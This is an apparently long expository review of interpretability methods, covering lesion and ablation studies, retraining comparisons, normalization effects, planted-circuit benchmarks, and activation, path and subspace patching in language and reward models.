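Lesion studies are hard to judge when nobody knows how the brain does the task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It ran early home computers, and a nearly identical version ran an Atari games console. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

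They disabled the transistors one at a time by holding each one's input high, so that it stayed on permanently. This is closer to replacing an activation with a constant than to removing a part. They counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

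The chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, which any program can use. Someone who treated the chip like a brain might still conclude from the 186 that it has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, which Jonas and Kording call grossly misleading. Suppose that a transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit in one particular position. If Donkey Kong needs such an addition to start and the other two games don't, disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that needed the same addition would fail too, so the transistor looks specific to Donkey Kong only because of the games the researchers chose.

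This mistake can happen without damage to a shared channel. The transistor does perform a step that the game needs, and the error is describing that step as part of one game. But shared channels may also have affected some of the results. Some transistors connect the chip's registers, which each store a number, to a data bus, a set of wires that several parts share. A transistor stuck in the "on" position could keep one register's value on the bus while other parts need it, and the game's failure would then count as that transistor's effect.

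Jonas and Kording suggest controlling the chip's behaviour more tightly. If the chip performed the same mathematical operation at every step, researchers could learn more from a failure about the circuit responsible for that operation. Jonas and Kording could not do this with their games, which involve many operations even before the first frame appears.

### From brains to artificial networks

Two controls in the orbitofrontal study would work equally well in an artificial network. Rudebeck and colleagues damaged the channel while leaving most of the region intact, and the disputed deficits returned. They also included a task that the fibre-sparing lesion did impair. Without it, the normal results on the other tasks could have meant that the injections had failed.

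The practical difficulties are much smaller in a network. A lesion to a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex is permanent, so Rudebeck and colleagues had to compare different animals, and no injection kills exactly the intended cells. With a network, a researcher can restore the original weights after each ablation and test every head in the same model on the same inputs. They can also cut at any point in the computation, for instance just before the output projection, or disable several heads at once. Jonas and Kording had the same freedom with their simulated chip, but they still did not learn what a transistor was for.

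Brains and language models also respond to damage on different timescales. Hu and colleagues compare the finches' recovery with self-repair in language models. In both cases, the measured effect depends on how the rest of the system responds. Self-repair happens within a single run and makes the ablated component's score too small. In the finches, HVC failed at first, so the immediate effect made Nif look too important. A single ablation in a network could involve both errors.

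A network with fixed weights never recovers by itself. The closest equivalent to recovery is retraining, where the researcher decides what may change. For example, a researcher could retrain only the scales and shifts in the normalization layers. If performance returned, the original drop in performance probably came from activity outside the normal range, rather than from missing information that the rest of the network could not supply.

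## Tests where the right answer is known

To show that an ablation blamed the wrong component, a researcher needs another way to find the right one. Tian retrained the network without the suspected part, and also used artificial data for which one can calculate the best possible accuracy. Other researchers train a network to do a task with components they have chosen beforehand, then test whether a method picks out those components.

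### How normalization carries information along a sequence

Tian's networks give each of the 4,096 positions in a sequence one of two labels. They consist mainly of convolutions, which compute a position's new value from a fixed window of positions around it. The full network has nine blocks, each with a wider window than the last. The convolutions can use information from 9 positions with only the first block, and from 2,049 with all nine. Engineers call this span the receptive field and often justify the later blocks by how much they widen it.

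Each block also contains two normalization layers, which connect distant positions if they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the whole sequence, however short the convolutions' window is. Differentiating the normalization formula for z shows how strong this connection is. Write N for the number of values that go into the statistics and x̂ = (x − μ)/σ for a standardized value. Raising the input at position s by a small amount ε raises μ by ε/N and σ by x̂_s ε/N, so the effect on the output at position t is

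∂z_t/∂x_s = (γ/σ) [δ_ts − (1 + x̂_t x̂_s)/N]

where δ_ts is 1 if s and t are the same and 0 otherwise. The full table of these derivatives is the layer's Jacobian.

When s and t differ, only the second term in the brackets remains, and its size is about 1/N. In Tian's main setup, the statistics covered 8 channels (separate values at each position) and 4,096 positions, so N was 32,768. Each cross-position effect was therefore about 0.00003 times the effect of a position's own input. A researcher who changed one position at a time would see almost no effect at the others and might conclude that distant positions don't matter.

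Together, though, the small cross-position terms are as large as the direct term and opposite in sign. The standardized values average zero, so summing (1 + x̂_t x̂_s)/N over every s gives exactly 1, and the whole row of the Jacobian sums to (γ/σ)(1 − 1) = 0. The row must also sum to zero because adding a constant to every input raises the mean by that constant and leaves the output unchanged. In a numerical check with N = 256, Tian found a direct term of 0.9766 and cross-position terms that summed to −0.9766, though their average size was only 0.0046.

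This route exists only if the layer computes its statistics across positions in the current input at inference. Batch normalization pools across positions during training but normally uses stored averages at inference, so its cross-position terms are then exactly zero. They are also zero in a transformer's usual normalization, which treats each position separately.

How useful the route is depends on the task. To a first approximation, the pooled statistics reveal what proportion of positions have each label. When labels come in long runs, many sequences have the same label from end to end, and the proportion then gives the answer everywhere. Let n be the expected number of label switches in a sequence. The proportion varies around one half with a variance of about 1/(4n), so someone who knew only the proportion, and guessed the commoner label at every position, would beat chance by about

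√((2/π) · 1/(4n)) = 1/√(2πn)

The formula gives 0.127 at about ten switches per sequence, where the exact value is 0.129. It fails below about one switch per sequence, where Tian calculated the values directly. With 0.09 switches per sequence, the best possible accuracy from the whole sequence was 97.6%, and the proportion alone was enough to reach it. The best possible accuracy from 9 positions was about 55%. A trained network with a receptive field of 9 positions reached 96.7%, so it could not have relied on its convolutions alone.

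### Removing blocks and training without them

To measure what the later blocks contribute, Tian used simulated chromosomes pieced together from two populations. The network had to label each position with the population it came from. For a second dataset, Tian pieced together real chromosome 22 sequences from the 1000 Genomes Project, taken from people of European ancestry in Utah and Gujarati Indians in Houston, so the correct labels were known there too.

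Tian ablated a trained network by removing the eight blocks after the first. Each block adds its output to a running total, so a block can be removed without substituting another value for its output. For comparison, Tian trained a network that had only the first block from the start.

| Data | Accuracy lost by ablation | Accuracy lost by training without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated genomes (average of five difficulty levels) | 0.3511 | 0.0423 | 8.3 |
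| 1000 Genomes | 0.2919 | 0.0181 | 16.1 |

Tian's explanation is that the ablation removed the blocks' normalization layers along with their convolutions. A network trained without the blocks learns to get a summary of the sequence from its remaining normalization layers. The ablated network has those layers too, but its weights were trained to use the ones the ablation removed.

The two estimates would normally differ somewhat even without a shared channel, because a network can adapt during retraining. Tian therefore repeated the comparison at one difficulty level, changing only the normalization and keeping the task, data, random seeds and rest of the architecture the same.

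| What the normalization statistics cover | Route along the sequence in use? | Lost by ablation | Lost by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| Whole batch in training, stored averages in use | No | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| Whole sequence, each channel separately | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
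| Whole sequence, channels in groups | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

This is strong evidence that normalization along the sequence causes the disagreement, but almost all of the change is in the retraining column. Ablation reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount in all five networks, whether or not the task could be done without the blocks. One reason is that ablation brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, from 95.1% to 51.4% in the per-position network and from 96.1% to 55.1% in the network with grouped channels. The ratios depend on this floor as well as on the network, so there is no reason to expect a factor of 8 or 16 on another task.

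The control leaves some doubt about what causes the ablation loss. The final layer of an ablated network receives a total that lacks eight blocks' contributions, which never happened in training. Part of the loss may therefore come from these unfamiliar values rather than from cutting the route, and retraining repairs both kinds of damage. The per-position networks can't settle this because they lose the long-range information either way. Retraining only the final layer of the ablated network could show whether the summary still reached it.

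Ablation also produced a false trend. Tian removed only the last six blocks and measured how much of the network's accuracy above chance remained. The share fell from 79% on the easiest version of the task to 28% on the hardest, which suggests that harder tasks rely much more on these long-range blocks. In networks trained without those blocks, the share fell only from 97% to 90%.

As a check, Tian recommends training the network again with normalization that does not pool along the sequence, then repeating the attribution. If the conclusion changes, the original figure included the effect of the normalization route. But repeating only the ablation would have missed the problem in the table above, where the loss after ablation is 0.410 with the route and 0.437 without it. The problem shows up in the retrained losses, which are 0.045 with the route and 0.374 without it, so the check should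 include networks trained without the blocks under both kinds of normalization.

The study also used only three random seeds per measurement, and the retrained loss on real data was 0.0181 with a standard deviation of 0.0105, so the ratio of 16.1 is imprecise. The real data came from only one chromosome and one pair of populations. The effect also depends on long runs of labels. On simulated genomes with 0.29 switches per sequence, a longer receptive field helped 8.3 times as much without the normalization route as with it. With about ten switches per sequence, it helped only 1.3 times as much.

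Tian also read the code of 13 published sequence-labelling models and found the route in only two. The genomic models Enformer and Basenji lack it, though Tian had expected them to have it. The paper for another model describes a normalization layer that the released code creates but never applies, so someone who relied on the paper would have classified that model wrongly.

### What retraining measures

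Tian prefers retraining when the removed component contains sequence-wide normalization, but does not claim that it is better in general. Ablation measures how much a particular trained network depends on a component, while retraining measures how well a network can do if it never had that component.

Suppose one attention head in a language model copies names, and a model trained without that head learns to copy names with another. Retraining would show no drop in performance, although the head did all the copying in the original model. That result would help an engineer decide whether the next model needs the head, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which head copies names in the current model.

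Tian's ablated loss of 0.35 is correct for the trained network, but it does not justify using a long receptive field, because a network with a short one performs nearly as well.

Researchers had a similar dispute about inputs. An attribution method for images scores how much each pixel matters to a classifier, and researchers can test the scores by deleting the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls. But as *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out, the output may change only because the model was never trained on such damaged images. To avoid this problem, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted the pixels from the dataset and trained five new models on the altered images for each method and amount of deletion. They called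 the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

ROAR is easier to interpret when accuracy falls than when it doesn't. A fall means that the deleted pixels held information the remaining ones could not replace. But Hooker and colleagues note that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. In the 2021 paper's ROAR test on a set of small photographs, accuracy did not fall for three attribution methods until 70% of the pixels were gone. The three methods may rank pixels badly, or a classifier may be able to classify the photographs from the other 30%.

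*GANMEX* (2020) objects that retraining tests a series of new models, so the result reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about the model under study. The objection also applies to Tian's yardstick, though Tian's controls partly answer it. Where normalization provided no path along the sequence, retraining recovered little of the loss, so retraining does not automatically make up for missing blocks.

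### Networks with a planted circuit

A more direct test is to train models so that components chosen in advance perform the computation. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers this way in *InterpBench*, basing 85 of them on short programs, such as one that detects spam from keywords. The tool Tracr can turn such a program directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, which makes the network a poor stand-in for an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues instead used the Tracr version as a template and trained a new transformer to follow it.

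They assigned each step of the program to an attention head or MLP layer in the new network, and left the remaining components unassigned. Training then penalized three kinds of error:

- The network gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- The researchers patch an assigned component with its value from another input, and the answer differs from the template's answer after the same patch.
- They patch an unassigned component in the same way, and the answer is no longer correct for the original input.

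If V is an unassigned component, b the original input, s the other input and y_b the correct answer for b, the last penalty is

sum over b and s of Loss(y_b, output on b with V set to its value on s)

Earlier work had used only the first two penalties. Gupta and colleagues found that in networks trained that way, the unassigned components often did part of the computation, even though the assigned ones responded correctly to patching. With the last penalty added, the unassigned components still write to the same residual stream, but differences in what they write from one input to another should not affect the answer.

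Gupta and colleagues then replaced one component at a time in their 16 main models and counted how often the answer changed. With patching or mean ablation, no unassigned component changed more than 9% of answers, and in 12 models none changed as much as 1%. With zero ablation, at least one unassigned component had an effect in 8 of the 16 models. In a model that compares the shares of opening and closing tokens so far, half of the unassigned components each changed at least 75% of answers. In the spam detector, zeroing a component in the true circuit changed no answers, while zeroing one outside it changed 10%, so ranking the components by zero ablation would have blamed the wrong one.

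This probably happens because training lets an unassigned component contribute a constant, as long as the contribution doesn't depend on the input in a way that matters. Later components can come to rely on that constant, and zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

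Patching was bound to give nearly the right answer on this test, because training directly penalized any effect of patching an unassigned component. The test also patched only one component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues set all the unassigned components to their means at once, accuracy fell below 80% in 5 of the 16 models. They suggest that such a large intervention pushes activations outside their normal range, but the drop also means that the "known circuit" is an approximation.

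Even so, the separation is much clearer than in an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues patched the components of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, using the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Patching a component in the circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, but some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. Because the circuit wasn't planted, nobody can tell whether those outside components have inflated scores or are real parts of the mechanism that the earlier researchers missed.

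### How often methods choose the wrong connections

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses a planted circuit to compare methods of circuit discovery. The model has six layers with four heads each and does a version of the name-completion task. Each method scores the connections between components, and the benchmark reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method gets 1, and random scores should get about 0.5.

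Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary models, where they could only measure how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, N is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. They calculate f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and report the average distance from 1. The table compares this distance in GPT-2 small with the AUROC on the planted circuit. Attribution patching, which appears in four of the rows, uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch without running it.

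| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of single neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of connections, with means as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
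| Attribution patching of connections, gradients averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask over all connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Even the best method ranked a false connection above a true one about 19% of the time. Exact patching did so about 72% of the time, although it was the best method on GPT-2 small. A researcher who had only the GPT-2 small results (the last column) would therefore have chosen exact patching.

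Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the poor result. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Neither reason is fully convincing. Too few examples would add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.28 means that the ranking was partly reversed. The learned mask, which considers many connections at once, was not the best method either. The comparison used only one small model, on which random scores got 0.44, so the smaller gaps between methods may not mean much.

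Results from the 16 main InterpBench models show that direct intervention can succeed. Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose removal makes little difference. Unlike exact patching in MIB, it tests each connection with the previously rejected ones already removed. ACDC did significantly better than plain attribution patching and was statistically indistinguishable from the version that averages gradients.

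But training left these networks with very small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues think may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, and argue that a method that fails on such small models will also fail on large ones. The small gradients are a reason to doubt that, since a method could fail here because of how these networks were trained.

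The two columns of the table can disagree because faithfulness is a weak test for bystanders, the components that do nothing for the task. Adding one to a circuit leaves f unchanged and only takes up space. Faithfulness also favours methods that use the same replacement values as the test. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit by patching in values from a second input, and they give this mismatch as one reason why circuits found using means scored worse. On the planted circuit, using means did slightly better than plain attribution patching.

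More recent results still rely mostly on faithfulness. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report on a competition based on MIB, in which the most effective circuit-finding approaches combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Filtering should remove components that scored high by chance, but it would not remove an uninvolved component that scores high every time because it shares a channel with the components that perform the task.

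The circuit tests in both benchmarks replace the outputs of separate components or connections, so they don't measure how often cutting a shared channel leads to the wrong answer. Planted networks would be well suited to measuring this. A researcher could run the faulty code that Huang found, which erases slices after the output projection, on these networks and count how often an unassigned head gets the blame.

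## Targeted ablation, activation patching and path patching

### Where to zero a head

Huang compared the faulty code with a corrected version on GPT-2 small, using a word-copying task. Each prompt listed four common English words and then repeated the first three, as in "river table cloud music. river table cloud", and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang scored each head by how much removing it lowered the log-probability (natural log) of the right word. A fall of 0.41 means the probability drops by about a third.

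The faulty version zeroes a head-sized slice after the output projection has mixed the heads, while the corrected version zeroes the slice before that projection. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers, and found a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap in the top five.

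The results would not have revealed the mistake, because the faulty code, like correct code, makes the model worse and produces a ranking. Huang proposes automatic tests on a small model to catch such errors. They check that the ablation zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input, changes no other value there, and has no effect once it is switched off. The faulty code fails these tests because it changes the model's output without changing the projection's input.

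Even when an ablation is correctly placed, a head can score high by chance, because one of the 144 heads must rank first. Huang therefore picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured their effects again on 100 others. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five.

| Average fall in log-probability from removing one head | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
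|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Five chosen heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

None of the random sets matched the chosen heads' effect on copying (p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give). So the model depends on these heads more than on others when it copies.

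The last two rows test whether the damage is specific to copying. Huang also gave the models addition problems and subtracted the drop in the log-probability of the right answer on those from the drop on copying. In GPT-2 small the difference was 0.139, so removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27, two thirds of its effect on copying. Nearly 8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The evidence for specificity was much stronger in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001).

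Arithmetic is not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 small got every sum wrong. Its accuracy could not fall further, which is one reason Huang used log-probability. But a lower log-probability on a task the model can't do may reflect something other than damage to arithmetic, such as the model assigning less probability to numbers in general.

Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers. Their output stays in the residual stream, where all later layers can use it, so removing these heads could disturb many tasks. This would explain the weak specificity, though Huang did not test it.

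### Choosing the replacement value

Huang replaced heads only with zeros and lists this as a limitation. Li and Janson recommend the least harmful constant, which they used to measure spoofing, for ablation in general. They call this optimal ablation. For a component A, the constant is

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of Loss(output with A set to a, original output)

They start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

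No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage than a*. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The loss from a random choice is the average of the losses from those constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. This is why Li and Janson count any damage beyond that of a* as spoofing.

Li and Janson checked the scores against a more careful replacement, the component's value on the same sentence with different names. The ranking of heads and MLP layers under this replacement correlated at 0.907 with the ranking under optimal ablation, 0.825 with mean ablation and 0.590 with zero ablation. This is encouraging, although the replacement used for comparison is also an ablation and may involve some spoofing too.

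The choice of replacement value also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson tested the hand-found circuit for the name task by ablating everything outside it. With the usual replacements, automatic searches could find smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the hand-found one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They infer that much of the hand-found circuit's apparent failure was spoofing by the components outside it. The constants, which they train on the task, may instead make up for some of what the circuit lacks.

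Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of shared channels. In the block K example, other components contribute 6 points through a channel inside the block. Replacing everything that leaves K with the best constant would still lose those 6 points, because no constant can carry the other components' signals.

In an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, an independent researcher found that the replacement value determined which head appeared to be responsible for a feature. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. This feature became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. To find its source, the researcher removed heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences containing a repetition.

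| Head removed | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source under zero ablation, but no head does under mean ablation. The researcher concluded that zeroing had distorted the model's behavior, because its heads never output exactly zero during training.

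That may be right, but mean ablation could also have missed a real effect. The means came from the same 2,000 sequences, which all contained a repetition. If head 3 writes roughly the same "seen before" signal on each of them, its mean includes that signal and the feature stays active. A mean taken over text without repetitions would help distinguish the two explanations. Another feature fell by about 30% under both methods when the researcher removed head 6. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, so we can't tell from it how often the methods disagree.

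### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

In activation patching, the researcher decides what the replacement has in common with the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. Suppose we want to know whether a certain MLP layer helps the model recall where the Colosseum is. We measure the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". (The numbers below are invented.)

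1. Clean run. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations. The score difference is 4.
2. Corrupted run. Run it on the Louvre prompt. The difference is −3, so the model prefers "Paris".
3. Replacement. Run the Louvre prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen layer, replace its output with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers run as usual. The difference is now 2.6.
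4. Normalized score. Divide the change by the largest change we would expect:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8

A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. We repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the same sequence of runs, and Li and Janson use the same fraction with probabilities instead of score differences.

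The two prompts should match word for word apart from the intended difference, because a value saved from one goes into the same position in the other. This limits the method to tasks where such pairs exist.

### Why shared content cancels out

Suppose the layer writes s + c on the Colosseum prompt and s + l on the Louvre prompt. Here s is what the prompts have in common, for example that the text is English and the answer is a place, while c and l concern the two landmarks. The replacement changes the layer's output by

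(s + c) − (s + l) = c − l

so s drops out. Zeroing the layer on the Colosseum prompt would change its output by −(s + c), and a fall in performance might then only mean that the model had lost track of the language. The cancellation is exact for the layer's own output. The effect on the answer can still depend on s, because later layers are not linear.

The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment can find. Replacing the English prompt with "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the prompt's language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would show where it represents which fact to recall.

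Patching between two prompts can't detect anything the prompts share, even if the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts about which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that make the model answer with a country. A component with a low score doesn't matter for the difference between the prompts, but it may still matter for the task.

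Patching removes shared content and reduces the damage from unfamiliar values, but it doesn't separate signals that share a channel. A patch on everything that leaves block K, or on a slice after the output projection, still moves other components' signals.

### Restoring a value and corrupting a value

The steps above restore a clean value in a corrupted run. We could also do the reverse and insert the Louvre value into the Colosseum run to see whether the model stops answering "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a value tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour.

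The results can differ completely. Suppose two components, A and B, feed into a third, which produces the answer:

| What the third component needs | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either A or B | Answer restored | No effect |

Mueller's rule of both removing and injecting activity would find A in either case.

Restoring is especially likely to overstate the importance of components that carry a signal. A late layer's saved value was computed from the clean values of all the layers before it, so it can include their work. Inserting it may bring the answer back while every earlier component in the patched run is still corrupted. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, a head copies "Nobel" and a neuron produces "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring the answer back, although the neuron depends on the head. Restoring the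 head alone does nothing if the word "Peace" is missing too.

Corrupting doesn't reveal when a component only carries a signal, for the same reason ablation doesn't. To find out where a signal comes from and where it goes, we need to change one route at a time.

### Path patching

Suppose that in one model, component A affects the output C only through component B. In another, A affects C directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components can't distinguish these two cases. Path patching can, because it changes only what one component receives from another.

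*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which found the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, introduced path patching. It uses a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input to a later head or the final state of the residual stream.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations of both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver would get.
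3. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Compare the answer with the original one.

The heads frozen in step 2 keep their old outputs when the sender's value changes, so they can't pass the change to the receiver. The change can still reach the receiver through MLP layers and normalization, which the model recalculates. This form of path patching therefore doesn't fix the normalization problem in the earlier example, where B writes nothing in the direction that a later layer reads, but removing B raises the reading from 0.6 to 1.0. If B is the sender and the later layer is the receiver, the method attributes the whole rise to the route from B. To fix this, we would also have to freeze the number that normalization divides by.

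Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their output to a running total:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label lets us change one route and leave the others alone:

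output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

As an invented example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ triple its input. The real input is 1 and the replacement is 0.

| What receives 0 instead of 1 | Output | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 |
| The route through f₀ and then f₁ (x₃) | 6 | 6 |
| The route through f₀ straight to the output (x₁) | 10 | 2 |
| Both routes through f₀ (x₃ and x₁) | 4 | 8 |

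The last row shows patching f₀ as a whole, which gives f₀ a score of 8 but doesn't show that 6 of those points reach the output only through f₁.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test a well-known explanation of copying. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model expects "athan". On the usual account, a head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. A later head, called an induction head, looks for a token marked "N", finds "athan" and copies it. They studied a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers, in which two second-layer heads behaved like induction heads. They kept only the routes that the account names and gave every other route into these two heads a different text. The measure was

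proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss with only the named routes intact) / (average change with no route through the two heads intact)

The simple account explained 28.2% of the two heads' effect. Adding routes through the first-layer heads that carry information about the current token raised this to 48.6%. So the simple account left out much of what the two heads depend on, even though their attention patterns fit it. Ablating the heads could not have shown this, because it removes all their dependencies at once.

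Path patching still only finds where something happens, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that it does not consider what the parts compute. It also takes much more computation as models get deeper, because each new layer doubles the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, which gives about 17 million routes even if we treat each layer as one component. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with large parts such as the residual stream, moving on to smaller ones, and using path patching last.

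### High scores for early layers

A patching score can be high because many other components depend on the patched one. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. The models had 32 attention and 32 MLP layers. For each quality, such as helpfulness, Nadaf took one pair of answers, one better than the other, then inserted each layer's values for the worse answer into the run on the better answer and measured the change in the score.

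Nadaf compared this with direct attribution, which measures how much each layer's output adds to the final score. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, one of the two models, the two methods' rankings were almost opposite at the top.

| Rank | Direct attribution | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last MLP layer (5.60) | First MLP layer (30.31) |
| 2 | Second-last MLP layer (1.90) | Second MLP layer (11.53) |
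| 3 | Third-last MLP layer (0.91) | First attention layer (6.09) |

Over all 64 layers, the rank correlation was −0.445. Nadaf's explanation is that later layers can't recover what an early layer fails to supply, while parallel routes can make up for the loss of a late layer. The first MLP layer affects everything after it, but this doesn't show that it evaluates helpfulness, since it may only process the words for the layers that do.

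The explanation is less convincing for the last MLP layer, because no later layer can make up for it. That layer may instead add a similar amount to the scores of both answers. If so, the swap would change little.

The sizes of the patching effects are suspicious too. Over 200 helpfulness pairs, the two answers' final scores differed by 6.4 on average, but swapping one layer in one pair changed the score by 30. Replacing the whole run would normally change the score only by the difference between the two answers' scores. That difference may have been unusually large for this pair. More likely, because the answers are different texts, the patch put values for one answer's words at the positions of the other's. Later layers then receive combinations that never occurred in training. Very little cancels out between the two runs, and the patch does much of the damage that people use patching to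 avoid. Nadaf's software can flag patched values that lie far outside the normal range, which would help to test this explanation.

The result is also based on only six pairs, one per quality and model. Nadaf describes the individual correlations, which ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, as point estimates. On Skywork's correctness pair, attention layers in the middle of the network had the highest patching scores, so early layers don't always score highest.

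### Patching a single direction

Models often represent a property as a direction in a component's activations, so a researcher may patch only that direction instead of the whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can make a component look responsible for a task when the model doesn't use it for that task.

Let a be the component's value on the source prompt, b its value on the current prompt, and v a direction of length 1. The patch replaces b with

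b + (v·a − v·b)v

so that the component has the source prompt's amount in direction v and is otherwise unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies a number. It turns x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third value carries the signal to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, because its weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if changed.

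If we now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first and second values, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would give the same output. The disconnected first value differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers some of that difference to the dormant second value, which the network never uses on its own.

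Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. Their pairs of prompts for the name task differed only in which of the two names came first. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier research had found no significant contribution from it. They trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, so that patching either one would make the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

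| What they patched | Reduction in the gap between right and wrong name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

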